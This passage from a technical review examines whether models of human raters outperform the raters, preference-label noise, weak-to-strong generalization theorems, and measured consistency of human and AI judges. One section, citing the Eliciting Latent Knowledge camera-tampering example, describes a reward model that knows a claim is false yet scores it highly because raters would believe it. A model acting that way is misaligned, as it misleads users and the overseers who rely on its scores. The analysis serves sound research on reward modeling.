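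That average probably overstates the models' advantage somewhat. About four in five of the tasks were laboratory experiments, often with two or three cues and a criterion that the experimenter generated from a formula. Many of those papers didn't report unmodeled knowledge, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero. That assumption is reasonable when the cues contain all the relevant information, but it guarantees that the model outperforms the judge whenever the judge has a valid rule and applies it inconsistently. The average gain was .10 in the laboratory and .06 in the field.

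Many researchers also tested a model on the same cases they had fitted it to, which is another reason for caution. A regression with ten cues and 30 cases will fit about a third of the variation in the judge's judgments that is unrelated to the cues. If some of that variation was sound, say because the judge noticed something unusual about one patient, the model will look more accurate on those 30 cases than it would on new ones. The regression's weights may also suit those cases better than others. Karelaia and Hogarth say that only tests on new cases can establish a model's validity.

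Armstrong found eleven published comparisons of forecasts by experts and by models of them. The models were more accurate in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. In five of the eleven, the researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to fit them. Among the other six, Armstrong rates three gains as large, one as modest and one as negligible, and in the sixth the model was less accurate. One of the large gains is from the Oregon study, which had only 19 students by his count, and another is from a study of three job interviewers and 57 people hired. Models therefore seem to be more accurate than judges on new cases, but the tests with the most cases found smaller differences.

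Kaufmann and Wittmann limited their 2016 meta-analysis to tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies in which judges received feedback as they went. The meta-analysis covered 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models of judges. The average gain was .07. They count 42 tasks with a positive gain, but in their list of results, rounded to two decimals, only 35 are above zero, six are .00 and eleven are negative.

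Two of the positive results, gains of .73 and .67, are hard to believe. They come from a study in which eight students judged other students' scores on an attitude scale and a psychology exam, and both are for the attitude scale. Camerer had recorded a gain of .08 for the same study. These students account for almost all of the .29 average that Kaufmann and Wittmann report for novices making psychological judgments. Without them, the overall average would fall only slightly, to about .06.

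The 95% confidence interval for the overall gain runs from .01 to .13. The average gain is .03 for experts, with an interval from −.07 to .10, and .12 for novices, with an interval from .03 to .20. These intervals are about as wide as they would be for a single correlation with one observation per judge. That calculation isn't quite right, so the intervals are a rough guide at best. Each judge and model faced the same cases, so much of the chance variation cancels out when one correlation is subtracted from the other, which would make the true intervals narrower. But judges in the same study also shared those cases, so they aren't fully independent, which would make the true intervals wider.

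Kaufmann and Wittmann also give a much higher estimate, .23, after correcting for flaws in the studies' measurements. The method comes from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013). Measurement error makes correlations look smaller than they are. The correction for knowledge (G) divides the observed value by the square root of the product of the judge's and the criterion's reliabilities, with a further adjustment if the cases varied unusually little or much. If both reliabilities are .80, an observed G of .60 becomes .75.

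This correction seems too generous. Error in the criterion shrinks both correlations in the same proportion, so correcting for that error alone would raise the gain from .07 to .23 only if the criterion's reliability were below .10, which would make it nearly useless. Much of the increase must therefore come from the other adjustments, including the one for the judge's unreliability. But the regression has already removed most of the judge's noise, so adjusting for it again may count the same benefit twice. The correction is even larger in medicine, where it raises the gain from .01 to .35.

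The corrected figures also reverse the pattern for expertise, with a gain of .22 for experts and .17 for novices. These figures cover 44 of the 52 tasks, and the uncorrected gains Kaufmann and Wittmann report for those 44 show the same reversal, at .13 for experts and .02 for novices. They found only one study that compared experts and novices directly, and they call for more. In that study, two experienced weather forecasters and two students predicted temperature and rainfall, and the models' gain was .00 on all four tasks.

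### Conditions that help or hurt

Models have the largest advantage when the judge gets a short list of facts and has little experience with the task. In one experiment, 103 students estimated the marathon times of 40 runners from four facts about each. The models' advantage ranged from .16 to .24, depending on how the researchers displayed the facts.

The model's advantage is smaller when judges have to infer the cues, for instance by interviewing someone instead of reading a table of scores. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the average gain was .10 when the researchers supplied the cues and .05 when the judges had to infer them. Unmodeled knowledge averaged .03 with supplied cues and .13 with inferred ones, apparently because judges who observed a case directly used information that the researchers hadn't recorded. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who inferred them were more accurate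 than judges who were given them (.62 against .46), even though they were less consistent.

The average gain there was also smaller for experts (.01) than for novices (.11). The experts were hardly more consistent than the novices (.83 against .79), and their weights matched the best ones less well. But their unmodeled knowledge averaged .17, compared with .03 for novices. A linear model of an expert loses that knowledge, which roughly cancels what it gains by being consistent.

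The gain also depended on how much the cues overlapped, averaging .11 when they were unrelated and .04 when they were highly correlated. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people can substitute one cue for another when the cues carry much the same information. A judge who looks at grades for one applicant and test scores for the next is inconsistent, but loses little accuracy if applicants with high grades also tend to have high test scores.

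The gain may also depend on the type of criterion. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of .08 when the criterion was an objective fact, such as whether a company went bankrupt, and .03 when it was somebody's opinion, such as a physician's rating of how ill a patient was. The second figure comes from only four tasks, and its interval runs from −.19 to .25.

Some apparent failures come from the model's form. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which half of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers got 74% right and the models of them 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their models. Goldberg noticed that a few companies had extreme values on some of the ratios, which can distort a regression. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers, so the officers' apparent advantage had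 come mostly from badly specified models.

In a 1963 study by Lawrence Grebstein, ten clinicians and five students estimated people's IQs from summaries of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Models of the judges did worse than the judges themselves, by .14 and .17 for two sets of clinicians and by .19 for the students. According to the lens model equation, these losses mean that the judges were right more often than not when they departed from their fitted rules. But with ten cues and only 30 profiles, chance could produce much of that pattern. Hammond's ten clinicians did a very similar task with 78 patients, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list a gain of .05 from replacing those clinicians with their models.

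### When the judge relies on the wrong cues

Armstrong warns that consistency can backfire when experts use invalid cues. His example is the only one of his eleven comparisons in which the model did worse than the experts. In Israel, 116 army interviewers rated 26,197 conscripts on several traits and then on their overall chance of success. The researchers fitted a model to each interviewer's overall ratings and checked which conscripts later got into serious disciplinary trouble, such as desertion. The interviewers' ratings correlated .230 with this outcome, and the models' predictions correlated .216. With so many conscripts, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Armstrong points out that the interviewers gave higher ratings to independent conscripts, although there is no reason to expect independent people to stay out of trouble.

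That explanation is incomplete, because rewarding independence would have hurt the interviewers' own ratings too. Suppose a rule has a validity of .10 because it includes some useless cues, and the judge applies it with a consistency of .80. If the judge has no unmodeled knowledge, the judge's validity is .08 and the model's is .10, so the model is still more accurate. Consistency does harm only if the rule as a whole has negative validity. If its validity were −.10, the judge's would be −.08 and the model's −.10. The interviewers' rule had positive validity, so their advantage must have come from something they noticed that the trait ratings didn't capture.

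Predictions of violence among psychiatric patients support this. Armstrong describes a study in which 15 psychiatrists judged which of 40 patients would become violent. The psychiatrists treated suspicious patients as dangerous. Suspiciousness correlated .49 with their predictions but −.03 with actual assaults. Yet in what appear to be the same data, with 15 psychologists added, Kaufmann and Wittmann report that models of the judges did better than the judges by .06, so consistency still helped on average despite the invalid cue.

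The model would still have hurt some patients. If a man was suspicious but showed no other sign of being dangerous, an inconsistent psychiatrist might sometimes have overlooked his suspiciousness and judged him correctly, but the model would have counted it against him every time. Armstrong's warning therefore applies most strongly to cases where an invalid cue decides the outcome, which an average over all cases can hide.

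Models can also miss rare but decisive facts, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called broken-leg cues. If a racehorse has a broken leg, its past results no longer matter, but a model that includes only past results would still recommend betting on it. This is a strong argument in principle for keeping the human judge, but Armstrong knew of no study in which missing such cues had proved a serious problem. Yu and Kuncel suggest that such facts are rare by definition, and that people who look for them tend to see them where they don't exist.

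Camerer's claim that bootstrapping slightly improves judgments under almost any realistic conditions is therefore about right for inexperienced judges who are given the relevant facts. For experts, and for judges who gather their own information, the average gain is so close to zero that many individual results are negative. His further claim, that people can confidently apply the method without a criterion, needs more support. Without a criterion, they can't check whether higher scores under the judge's rule go with better outcomes. If corn judges all agree about ear length, for example, their judgments give no reason to doubt the rule.

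### What carries over to reward models

Bootstrapping should also work for reward models, because it depends only on raters being inconsistent. The human studies suggest that the gain from removing one person's inconsistency will usually be small, perhaps a few percentage points when choosing between two answers. Raters who skim an answer and judge only its text resemble the novices, for whom the gains were largest. Specialists who look up a reference or run a piece of code are more like the experts and interviewers, whose departures from their own rules were often useful. Models also gained less when cues overlapped, and the features of AI answers overlap a good deal, since longer answers tend to include more detail and more sources.

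The evidence is mixed for cases where developers average the labels of several raters. Modeling the average judgment didn't help in Goldberg's study or in a study of 16 insurance managers who predicted which sales agents would succeed. It did help with the Oregon committee, whose ratings were averages from about five people, but that result comes from very few students.

The findings on random weights carry over poorly to reward models. They depend on someone having already turned each case into a few numbers and decided which direction is better for each. In hiring, for example, it is safe to assume that more leadership ability is good. A reward model is not given scores for accuracy or clarity. It has to detect such qualities in the text and learn from the labels whether raters like them, so the raters' knowledge and mistakes both matter more than they did for Dawes and Corrigan. If raters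 prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, the model can learn the wrong direction for a cue, which did far more damage in the two-cue example than a wrong weight.

Reward models also have far more to estimate. Dawes cites a rule of thumb that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights do better than equal ones on new cases. Goldberg's models had 11 cues and stopped improving at about 123 patients. A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable weights, too many for any realistic number of labels to meet that standard. It can work only because it has already learned useful representations of text in pretraining, so it has much less to learn from the labels. The extra weights could also let it handle skewed inputs like Libby's ratios without anyone rescaling them first.

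Researchers in the human studies could check judgments against the patients' actual diagnoses, the students' grades and which companies had failed. Work on reward models often lacks such a check. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels, which guards against overfitting, but those labels generally come from the same raters or similar ones. If Hughes had tested his equation only on new ears rated by the same corn judges, it would have passed easily.

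## Theorems on learners that outperform their teachers

Most of the human studies fitted regressions to a few cues and measured the gain afterwards. Machine learning researchers have proved theorems about when a learner must do better than the people or models that labeled its training data, and some apply to learners far more flexible than a regression. The theorems differ on where the gain comes from, and many assume there is no shared error.

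### Random flips and systematic ones

A standard way to model careless rating, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) follows, is to give every label the same chance ε of coming out reversed, with ε below one half. If an attentive rater would prefer answer A with probability p, the share of labels favoring A is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε) × (p − ½)

The flips multiply the distance between p and one half by 1 − 2ε. When ε is below one half, the distance shrinks but keeps its sign. When ε is above one half, the sign changes:

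| Attentive rater prefers A | Labels favoring A with 20% flipped | Labels favoring A with 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 42% |
| 70% | 62% | 46% |
| 60% | 56% | 48% |

With 20% of labels flipped, A keeps its lead in all three pairs, although the gap between the fitted scores in the top row falls from 2.2 to 1.05. With 60% flipped, B leads in all three, and its lead is largest in the pair where A is clearly better.

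Even harmless flips increase the number of labels needed to establish which of two close answers is ahead. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, that number grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so it is about 2.8 times as high with 20% flipped as with none, and 25 times as high with 40%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 comparisons in which Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The scaling trend was the same as with clean labels but slightly less tight, and under the paper's theorem, more comparisons are needed before the trend sets in.

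Constant flips can also change the order of the scores when comparisons are sparse, because the flipped probabilities no longer follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose that A truly scores 4.5 above C, and B scores 4.4 above C, with another answer, M, halfway between B and C. Raters compare only A with C, B with M, and M with C. If 20% of the labels flip, the fitted gap between A and C is about 1.3. The fitted gaps between C and M and between M and B are about 1.05 each, or 2.1 in total, so B ends up above A. Comparing A directly with B would help prevent this, as would including the flip rate in the training formula.

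*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model needs to rank answers in the right order but doesn't need to predict the right probabilities. It proves that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels also agrees with the true order, if raters' accuracy is never below one half and depends only on how far apart the two answers are in quality. The guarantee is weak, since even a model that matched 99% of the labels would be guaranteed to order only about 60% of pairs correctly.

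A preference for length violates the condition on accuracy. Raters may be right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer but 40% of the time when it is shorter, even if the difference in quality is the same. If the better answer is shorter in a quarter of the pairs, the average error rate is only 22.5%, but 60% of the labels in that quarter are wrong.

Label flips in only one direction do damage at even lower rates. Suppose 70% of attentive raters would prefer the shorter of two answers, but half of that 70% choose the longer one because they mistake length for thoroughness. Nobody makes the opposite mistake. Only 35% of the labels have changed, but the shorter answer now has just 35% of the labels, so the majority favors the longer one.

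In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to undo such flips by estimating a separate flip rate for each pair and including it in the training formula. A pair with an estimated rate of one half has no effect on training, and above one half the training can push against the recorded label. The correction works if the estimated rates are accurate. They estimate the rates from the average length of the two answers, the size of the difference in length, and two measures taken from the model in training. They don't use which answer is longer, so their method can learn that raters make more mistakes on pairs of unequal length, but not that the mistakes favor the longer answer.

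### How an imitator can beat its experts

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study models that imitate experts' choices, such as chess moves. They assume that a randomly chosen expert labels each case and that the model learns the exact mixture of the experts' choices. They first prove that a model sampling from this mixture can never beat the best expert, because its average reward is the average of the experts' rewards.

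The model can do better if it favors its most likely output. In language models, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it does this. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely output. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if it would do so by always picking the most likely output.

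A model can outperform its teacher even if it learns from only one noisy expert. Suppose there are four possible moves, and the expert plays the best one 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all four. The expert then plays the best move 55% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, so a model that learns these probabilities and samples at a temperature near 0 plays the best move practically every time. The model would do the same if the expert picked at random 90% of the time, although the expert would then play the best move only 32.5% of the time and each of the others 22.5% of the time.

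Another proposition covers several experts who are each perfect in one area and guess at random everywhere else. With three experts, four moves and areas of equal size, each expert is right half the time. In any position, the specialist's vote raises the best move's share of the total probability to half, while each wrong move gets a sixth, so the low-temperature model is right everywhere.

Both results depend on the wrong choices being scattered. Suppose that in every position, the two experts who aren't specialists make the same mistake. That mistake then has two thirds of the probability, so the low-temperature model is never right. Each expert is still right a third of the time, in their own area. A reward model behaves like a low-temperature model without any special setting, because it always gives the higher score to the answer it predicts raters will prefer.

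Zhang and colleagues tested their theory by training networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human chess games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. Three networks learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, and each played 300 games against a chess engine. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, but the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The gain was large for the network trained on the weakest players, since a player rated 450 points above another should score roughly nine points out of ten against them.

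The benefit was concentrated in a few positions. Compared with ordinary sampling, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This pattern fits the idea that voting removes individual blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 network failed to improve because its players' mistakes were too similar. In common positions, players' moves varied less as the rating cap rose. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who often slips, while players rated 1500 may all lack the same knowledge. This is plausible, but three networks are too few to establish it. Voting also can't fully explain the gains, because most positions after about move 15 occur in only one game. In those positions there are no votes to count, and the network has to generalize from similar ones.

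In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term "skill denoising" for the removal of independent errors. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs written by simulated experts who held many false beliefs about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was only about as accurate as a single expert.

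Preference labels can't produce such a large gain. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many names, so the correct name could win with 20 votes out of 100. Raters who choose between two answers have only one way to be wrong, so if they were right 20% of the time, the worse answer would win four to one.

Abreu and colleagues distinguish denoising from skill selection, which can work even when nonexperts share misconceptions. Skill selection requires people to contribute more on subjects they know, as lawyers do on law. With two experts, whoever supplies more of the data on a case must also tend to be more accurate on it. Text from the web may meet this condition, but a labeling project that assigns answers to raters at random doesn't.

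In skill generalization, a model combines knowledge from different experts. One expert may know which town a person was born in, and another may know which country that town is in. A model trained on both could name the person's country of birth, although neither expert could.

### The misfit inequality

Weak-to-strong training means training a more capable model, the student, on labels from a less capable one, the teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain assumptions

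student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Errors here are average squared differences from the truth, and misfit is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's.

For example, suppose that two answers have the same content but one is padded, and both deserve a score of 6. The teacher gives the padded answer 9 and the other 5. The student cannot represent padding, so it must give both answers the same score, and 7 fits the teacher's two scores best. The teacher's squared errors add up to 10 and the student's to 2. The difference is 8, which equals the misfit between the student's scores and the teacher's. The student has dropped the teacher's preference for padding but kept its general leniency, so it still overrates both answers by 1. A student that could represent padding would copy the 9 and the 5, so both the misfit and the gain would be zero.

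The proof treats each possible scoring rule as a point in space. Training picks the point closest to the teacher among the rules the student can represent. Charikar and colleagues assume that this set of rules includes the truth and is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two members. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

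The inequality is attractive because developers can measure misfit without knowing the truth. But a high misfit shows that the student has improved on the teacher only if the student can represent the truth. If the padding were useful and the true scores were 9 and 5, the misfit would still be 8, but the teacher would have no error and the student's error would be 8. Charikar and colleagues add a term for this, which grows with the square root of the best error the student could achieve. The terms for limited data shrink only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes 16 times as many examples.

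For a regression fitted to a judge, the lens model gives the missing term exactly. If es and ee are the parts of the judgments and of the criterion that the cues leave unexplained, then

model's error = judge's error − misfit + 2 × covariance of es and ee

The covariance is positive when the judge has valid knowledge that the model doesn't capture. If the criterion is an exact weighted sum of the cues, ee is zero and the model's advantage over the judge equals the whole misfit. The inequality therefore excludes by assumption the kind of knowledge that made experts hard to beat in the human studies.

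*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and one closely related to cross-entropy, which developers normally use to train classifiers. The main result still requires a convex set. When the set isn't convex, a similar result holds for weighted averages of several models, with an extra error that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

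Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor a student that can represent the truth. They consider all the teachers that random variation in training could have produced, and average the errors over them. For squared error, their residual is

2 × (student's typical error) × (student's typical distance from the posterior mean teacher)

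where "typical" means the square root of the average square. The posterior mean teacher is the average of all the teachers that could have led to this student, weighted by how likely each one is. If the student matches it, the residual is zero and the student gains the full misfit.

The gain then comes entirely from averaging. Suppose an answer deserves a 6 and three equally likely teachers would give it 7, 8 and 9. Their average squared error is 4.67. A student that gives it 8, their mean, has a squared error of 4. The gain of 0.67 equals the variance of the teachers' ratings. The student still overrates the answer by 2 points, as the teachers do on average.

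Xu, Yao and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently large student approaches the posterior mean teacher in one kind of regression. The student's gain approaches B × (1 − γ), where B measures the teachers' random variation and γ is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. The student avoids three quarters of that variation when γ is 0.25 but only a tenth when γ is 0.9, because more labels from one teacher bring the student closer to that teacher. The example is also unusually favorable because the part of the output that all the teachers share shrinks to nothing as the number of dimensions grows, so almost everything the student fails to learn is noise.

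Experiments with language models by Xu, Yao and colleagues suggest that averaging is only part of the explanation. Students trained on the combined predictions of several teachers had lower errors than students trained on one teacher, mainly because their variance was lower. But on a dataset of product reviews, the systematic part of the students' error was much larger than the variance, and it fell the most as the students got larger. The researchers acknowledge that a fuller explanation would have to cover what a model learns in pretraining.

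### Gains from features and early stopping

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, add pretraining to the theory. Their student is a small neural network that learns to predict a reward, which depends on one direction in the space of possible inputs, such as how polite an answer is. They assume that pretraining has already narrowed the search to a small subspace containing this direction. The teacher's labels then only have to locate the direction within the subspace, so the number of examples needed depends on the size of the subspace instead of the whole space. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a subspace of 128, the well-initialized parts of the student reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect.

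Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its teacher because it learns the task while keeping abilities the teacher never had. This doesn't prove that the student judges the task better, and errors in the teacher limit how closely the student's direction can match the true one. They assume inputs that follow a bell curve and a reward that doesn't change when its input changes sign, and they analyze only one of the network's two layers. Their theorem explains how a few weak labels can bring out existing knowledge, but not how that knowledge would correct a consistent mistake in the labels.

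A student can also learn useful features while training on the teacher's labels, without pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies data in which some examples contain an easy signal, some a hard signal and some both. The teacher can use only the easy signal, so it guesses on examples that have only the hard one. When both are present, the easy signal lets the teacher label most examples correctly, and the student can learn that the hard signal also predicts those labels. The student can then judge examples on which the teacher would have guessed. Similarly, raters who notice only whether an answer cites a source could teach a reward model to recognize sound reasoning, if answers that cite sources also tend to be well reasoned.

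Oh and colleagues prove that with plenty of data, the student's error can come close to zero early in training. But when they kept training until the student fitted every label, its error rose back to nearly the teacher's level. The proof also requires enough examples with both signals. If raters reward citations in answers whose reasoning is no better than average, the labels contain no information about reasoning.

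In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show that early stopping alone can make a student more accurate than its teacher. Both networks have fixed random features and train only the final layer, but the student is much wider. The student learns the main pattern in the teacher's labels before it learns most of the mistakes. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the student's error can at best be the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01. Without early stopping, the student reproduces the teacher. The right stopping time depends on how complex the true pattern is, which developers may not know if they have no criterion to check against.

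### What judgments alone cannot reveal

These gains depend on assumptions about which parts of a teacher's labels are mistakes, which can't be determined from the labels alone. Suppose that 62% of labels favor answer A. This could happen if 70% of attentive raters prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, if 62% prefer A and none are flipped, or if 30% prefer A and 80% are flipped. All three explanations fit the data equally well, and more labels would only make the 62% estimate more precise.

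Stuart Armstrong (not the forecasting researcher) and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. For any reward function and any behavior, some planner turns one into the other. A rater who always picks the longer answer may value length, may value accuracy and mistake length for it, or may even value brevity and choose badly every time.

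Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The simplest explanations include one in which the person wants to do exactly what they do and never errs, and another in which the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. For any sensible explanation, there is also one of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and acts against those wants. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are longer than the simplest ones.

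Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in an essay on what he calls the "easy" goal inference problem, which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. Even then, he writes, nobody knows a general way to work out what the person wants. A perfect model of the person only imitates the person, so to do better, an AI system needs a model of the person's mistakes. He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is close enough.

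Judgmental bootstrapping requires less than this, because a model can remove occasion noise without separating the parts of a rater's judgment rule that reflect the rater's values from the parts that are mistakes.

Extra assumptions can settle the matter, but only if they are true. If flips are random and affect fewer than half of the labels, the 62% must mean that most attentive raters prefer A. But if most raters share a preference for length, the same assumption treats that preference as something they value. More detailed assumptions can reveal more. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) infers people's goals even from failed attempts by assuming that people plan a little way ahead, act and then plan again. This works because that way of planning explains the failures, and it would mislead if people failed for other reasons.

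Asking raters to reconsider provides new data, but treating the second judgment as the better one also requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument, and others in which question order changed the values people reported. Still, people often agree on who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what is reasonable, which an AI system would have to be given because it can't deduce them from behavior.

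The most direct solution is to test raters on answers of known quality. Suppose developers have 200 pairs in which the shorter answer is known to be better, and raters choose it only 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 47%, entirely below 50%, so the labels are misleading on pairs of this kind, and developers could correct for it. With 50 pairs, the interval would run from 26% to 54%, too wide to tell whether raters do worse than chance. To apply the correction to answers that nobody can check, developers must also assume that raters make the same mistakes on them.

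Knowledge from pretraining doesn't remove the problem either. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show. If someone tampers with the cameras so that everything looks fine, the model might have information about the tampering and still predict only the reassuring picture. A reward model could likewise contain the information that a claim is false and still score the answer highly. The rules "score true answers higher" and "score answers that raters will believe higher" fit the labels equally well where raters judge correctly, but the second rule fits better where raters are fooled.

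## Measurements of rater inconsistency and reward-model agreement

The theorems take the rate of flipped labels as given, but in practice someone has to measure it. Retest figures compare one rater's judgments of the same answers at different times, so they reflect only occasion noise. Most published figures are inter-rater, so they also include stable differences between people.

### The same rater, asked again

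The clearest retest figure for preferences comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%), repeating 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones.

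With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 79%. Some of the changes may also have been small, because a participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent.

Ratings on a 100-point scale show a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). Their most striking examples, such as the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100, come from 44 exact repeats selected because the scores differed, so they don't show how common such swings are.

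Some requests were rated for harm in two wordings. For a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, and 22% did the same for a request about how security researchers take an app apart. The app wordings averaged 48 and 49, so the individual differences canceled out, but the reactor wordings averaged 80 and 65. A reward model trained on these ratings would average out the inconsistency about the app, but would learn that one way of asking about the reactor is less harmful.

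A paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026 found that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped when inconsistent raters were excluded. The paper sorts prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and counts a rater as inconsistent if their scores vary a lot within a theme compared with their scores on random sets of prompts. It does not use retests to measure inconsistency. A careful rater who finds one privacy question harmless and another dangerous may therefore look inconsistent.

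The count of flips is also unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. According to their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. In a set of 150 prompts, 17 flips would be 11%, and only the sum of the two counts comes close to 18.6%. They also didn't test how many verdicts would flip if they dropped half of the raters at random, which would change some close verdicts. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how much damage inconsistent raters do.

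### Different raters on the same answers

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes the agreement figures from an early reward-model project, in which Stiennon and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons of summaries. Any two labelers agreed on 72% of comparisons. The project's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when they compared a model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy.

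Agreement has not risen much since then. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed on 71.4% of the pairs. They agreed more often on law than on the arts.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested people as a baseline for SAGE, their consistency test for AI judges. Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 questions. Their verdicts on a pair conflicted 14.5% of the time when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and 33.2% of the time when one model had written all the answers. The second, harder condition is closer to a reward model's task in training, where it compares answers from a single policy.

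For the SAGE baseline, Feng and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the answers in a different order, and gave the two orders to different people so that nobody could repeat a remembered choice. The conflicts therefore include differences in taste between the two people, so the baseline is not a retest figure.

The treatment of ties can also change these figures a great deal. For the MT-Bench conversations, Feng and colleagues cite human agreement of 63%, while *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites 81%, probably because one figure includes ties and the other doesn't. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons between AI-written research ideas. They gave opposite verdicts on 10%, and in the rest, one of them saw a tie and the other didn't.

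Averages over many people are much steadier than single ratings. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) puts the reliability of one person's rating at about .5. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, splits its human labels into random halves and finds a reliability of about .97 for the pooled preferences. Its creators warn that this figure is not a ceiling on human performance. The figure also doesn't show that the pooled preferences are right, because a mistake most people make would appear in both halves.

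### Are AI raters more consistent?

An AI rater's consistency depends partly on its settings, and one that always gives its most likely verdict can be almost perfectly repeatable. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labeled 1,000 texts twice, and the two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of .99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

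AI raters do worse when they compare chatbot answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that AI judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, but agreed with one another only 76% of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on MT-Bench gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of cases. Two of its runs therefore agreed at most 74% of the time on average, not far above the 68% for people who waited three days.

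In the SAGE study, 13 AI judges compared each pair in both orders. On the hard pairs, they contradicted themselves between 25% and 57% of the time, and ten of them did so more often than two students contradicted each other. This comparison favors the AI judges, because the students' figure also includes differences between people. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the students judged only a sample of the questions.

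AI judges can also contradict themselves across formats. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them directly. The scores conflicted with the direct comparisons in 23% of cases, and 15% of the sets of answers contained contradictions such as preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. Much of this inconsistency came from coarse scores and ties. When they used a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, the conflicts fell to 15%. A related method for the direct comparisons cut the contradictions to 4%. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so its preferences can't contradict each other in this way.

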